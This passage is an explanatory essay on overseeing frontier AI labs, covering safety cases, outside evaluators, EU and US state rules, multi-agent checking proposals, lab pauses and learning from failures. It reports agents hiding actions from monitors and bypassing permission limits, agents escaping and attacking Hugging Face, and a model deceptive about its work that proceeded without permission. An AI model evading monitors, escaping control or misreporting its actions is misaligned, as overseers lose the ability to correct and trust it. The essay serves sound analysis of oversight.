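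OpenAI reported by 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced a safety-case process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. All these reviewers belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI likewise each sent difficult decisions to their own boards, trusts or safety councils, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

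### What outsiders can see and stop

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that Altman offered access similar to what employees have.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on devices that stayed in the building.

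In three weeks, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions. This is strong evidence that outside access is worth having, because the company depends on those monitors and hadn't closed these gaps itself. In the worked example, the monitors could have missed a real escape because of the first flaw, even after catching all 300 staged ones.

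OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. They expect later reviews to be more open. Companies have good reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who sees the code could take trade secrets to a competitor, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a company acted on a warning.

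Government testers have had similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests OpenAI's systems under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought that attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. A safety case that treated the software and the model separately could have missed this attack.

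The table compares what these reviewers may look at with what they may prevent.

| Reviewer | May see | May stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's senior managers, under its guidelines | The safety case for a training run | The run |
| METR and Redwood, in the 2026 pilot | Internal code, documents and some staff | No reported power |
| CAISI, under its agreement with OpenAI | Products and early versions that OpenAI shares | No reported power |
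| The European Commission, since August 2026 | Documents and the model, including source code | The model's availability in the EU |

The Commission is the only outside body in the table that can take a model off the market. Under the EU AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

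These powers mainly cover models on the European market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the EU's rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It applies the company's risk process to released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. Rules that take effect at release would therefore have come too late to cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

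American states have proposed other arrangements. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits. A certifier could have withdrawn the certificate but couldn't have halted the model. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence.

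Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. If the leading model changes about every seven weeks, as Epoch AI found, seven models could take the lead between audits. An auditor could still check whether the company had written a safety case for each, whether anyone had used a veto, and how staff had handled alerts.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives an auditor no legal right to see or stop anything a company wants to keep private.

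Courts may act without a new AI law. That same month, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until OpenAI had safeguards approved by a third party. thezvi reports doubts about whether the US Constitution's free speech protections would allow such an order. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared standards body by early 2027, which could give auditors common requirements to check.

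### AI systems that check one another

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his co-authors would also use AI systems as checkers. They want many AI systems with different goals to compete and cooperate, so that others can counter any system that starts to do harm. For example, one system might follow strict rules, another might weigh consequences, and a third might mainly pursue truth. They call this diversity "agentic neurodivergence". They also argue that misalignment is inevitable, which doesn't follow from the undecidability results they use, but their proposal doesn't depend on that claim.

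Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested the idea in ten debates on subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth. In one set-up, commercial models including ChatGPT and LLaMA debated with a human expert who tried to provoke them. In the other, the open models Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama tried to provoke other open models. A debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when the speakers repeated themselves three times in a row. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in all.

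The commercial models mostly kept their positions, and their comments formed only a few groups by meaning. The open models changed their positions more often, and their comments formed more than 12 groups. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the commercial models' stability as both a benefit and a risk, because a model that is hard to push into a harmful position may also be hard to correct if it already holds one.

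In these debates, the agents that changed the open models' positions were the ones the researchers had told to be subversive. The experiment showed only that the group was easy to influence. This is a problem for the proposal, because bad agents can also corrupt any group that good agents can correct.

The measure of opinion change is also weak. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* gives each comment a stability score and records a change of opinion when the score falls below a threshold. The threshold is the median score for the topic minus half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the scores are symmetrical around the median, this equals the 25th percentile, so a quarter of the comments will fall below it even in a debate where nobody changes their mind, unless the fixed limits on the threshold override it.

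The preprint also claims that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, which is true if they fail independently. If each of five agents has a 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent, and one may be enough to cause serious harm. The other four protect people only if they notice in time and have the power to stop it. It is also doubtful that agents fail independently, since developers train many models on similar text, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack in July.

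ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* points out that ten debates reveal little about AI systems that run infrastructure or make medical decisions. The least novel part of the proposal, having a differently trained model review an agent's work, may be more useful than the rest. A company can measure how often the two make the same mistakes and include the result in a safety case.

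### What companies did when safety was costly

Company promises have already proved easy to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that, under early policies, a developer would halt development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in that case. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

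Yet within months, companies did slow down. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links this to the Hugging Face attack and to Astra's possible cyber capability. OpenAI's expanded monitoring also required continuing computing power, equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored. Barak had similarly argued for always devoting a fixed share of computing power to safety.

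After the misconfiguration in September, OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with no internet access for models in training. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, who quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

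These decisions show that a company in a race will sometimes give up time or money for safety. They are weaker evidence that it will do so whenever it should. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed incidents. The company decided when to stop and when to start again, and no outsider had to agree that the new safeguards were good enough.

The cancelled release is better evidence, because staff found the problem in tests and acted before the public could use the model. But Altman described it as a normal business decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. A model that deceives its customers is also a poor product, so we still don't know what a company would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

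Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), so we can't infer from the delay how Anthropic would respond to one.

OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. By December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each limit. This would remove some of the disadvantage of being cautious, but the proposal left open who would enforce it. The proposal also relied on a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates this measure with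 its own code, and outsiders can't verify it. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

### Learning from failures that could be fatal

Aviation improved because people could study each crash and change the next aircraft. Critics of the institutional approach fear an AI failure that leaves nobody able to do this. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi compares repeatedly patching the latest problem to "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch removes a fault that people could see, so the remaining faults may be the hardest to see. If a more capable model then fails, it may fail in a way nobody has prepared for.

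OpenAI replies that small failures come first and people can learn from them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried a model that could work on a problem for a long time. It failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

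The monitoring has improved since the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of that attack through its new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, since the designers knew what to look for. The September incident was a fairer test, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later.

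How reassuring this is depends on how often a small failure precedes a large one. Suppose that each new kind of dangerous behaviour has a 90 per cent chance of appearing first in a form that people survive and notice. If ten such kinds emerge, the chance that at least one gives no warning is 65 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, each kind would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of giving a warning first. Nobody has measured the real chance of a warning, and a model that hides its intentions would lower it.

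Barak is less worried that humanity couldn't recover from a single failure. He thinks humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence, which he compares to Kim Jong Un, whose country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. The comparison depends on other powers being strong enough to deter or contain the dangerous one. People would lose that protection if one AI system became far more capable than everything that opposed it.

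Institutions can at least learn from less damaging events. thezvi wants companies to record a misalignment incident as soon as a model attempts or intends something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Counting attempts might give a company hundreds of cases a year to study, instead of the one it might have if it counted only successful escapes. Staff can find those attempts only if the model's reasoning stays readable, which is one reason OpenAI advises against grading that reasoning.
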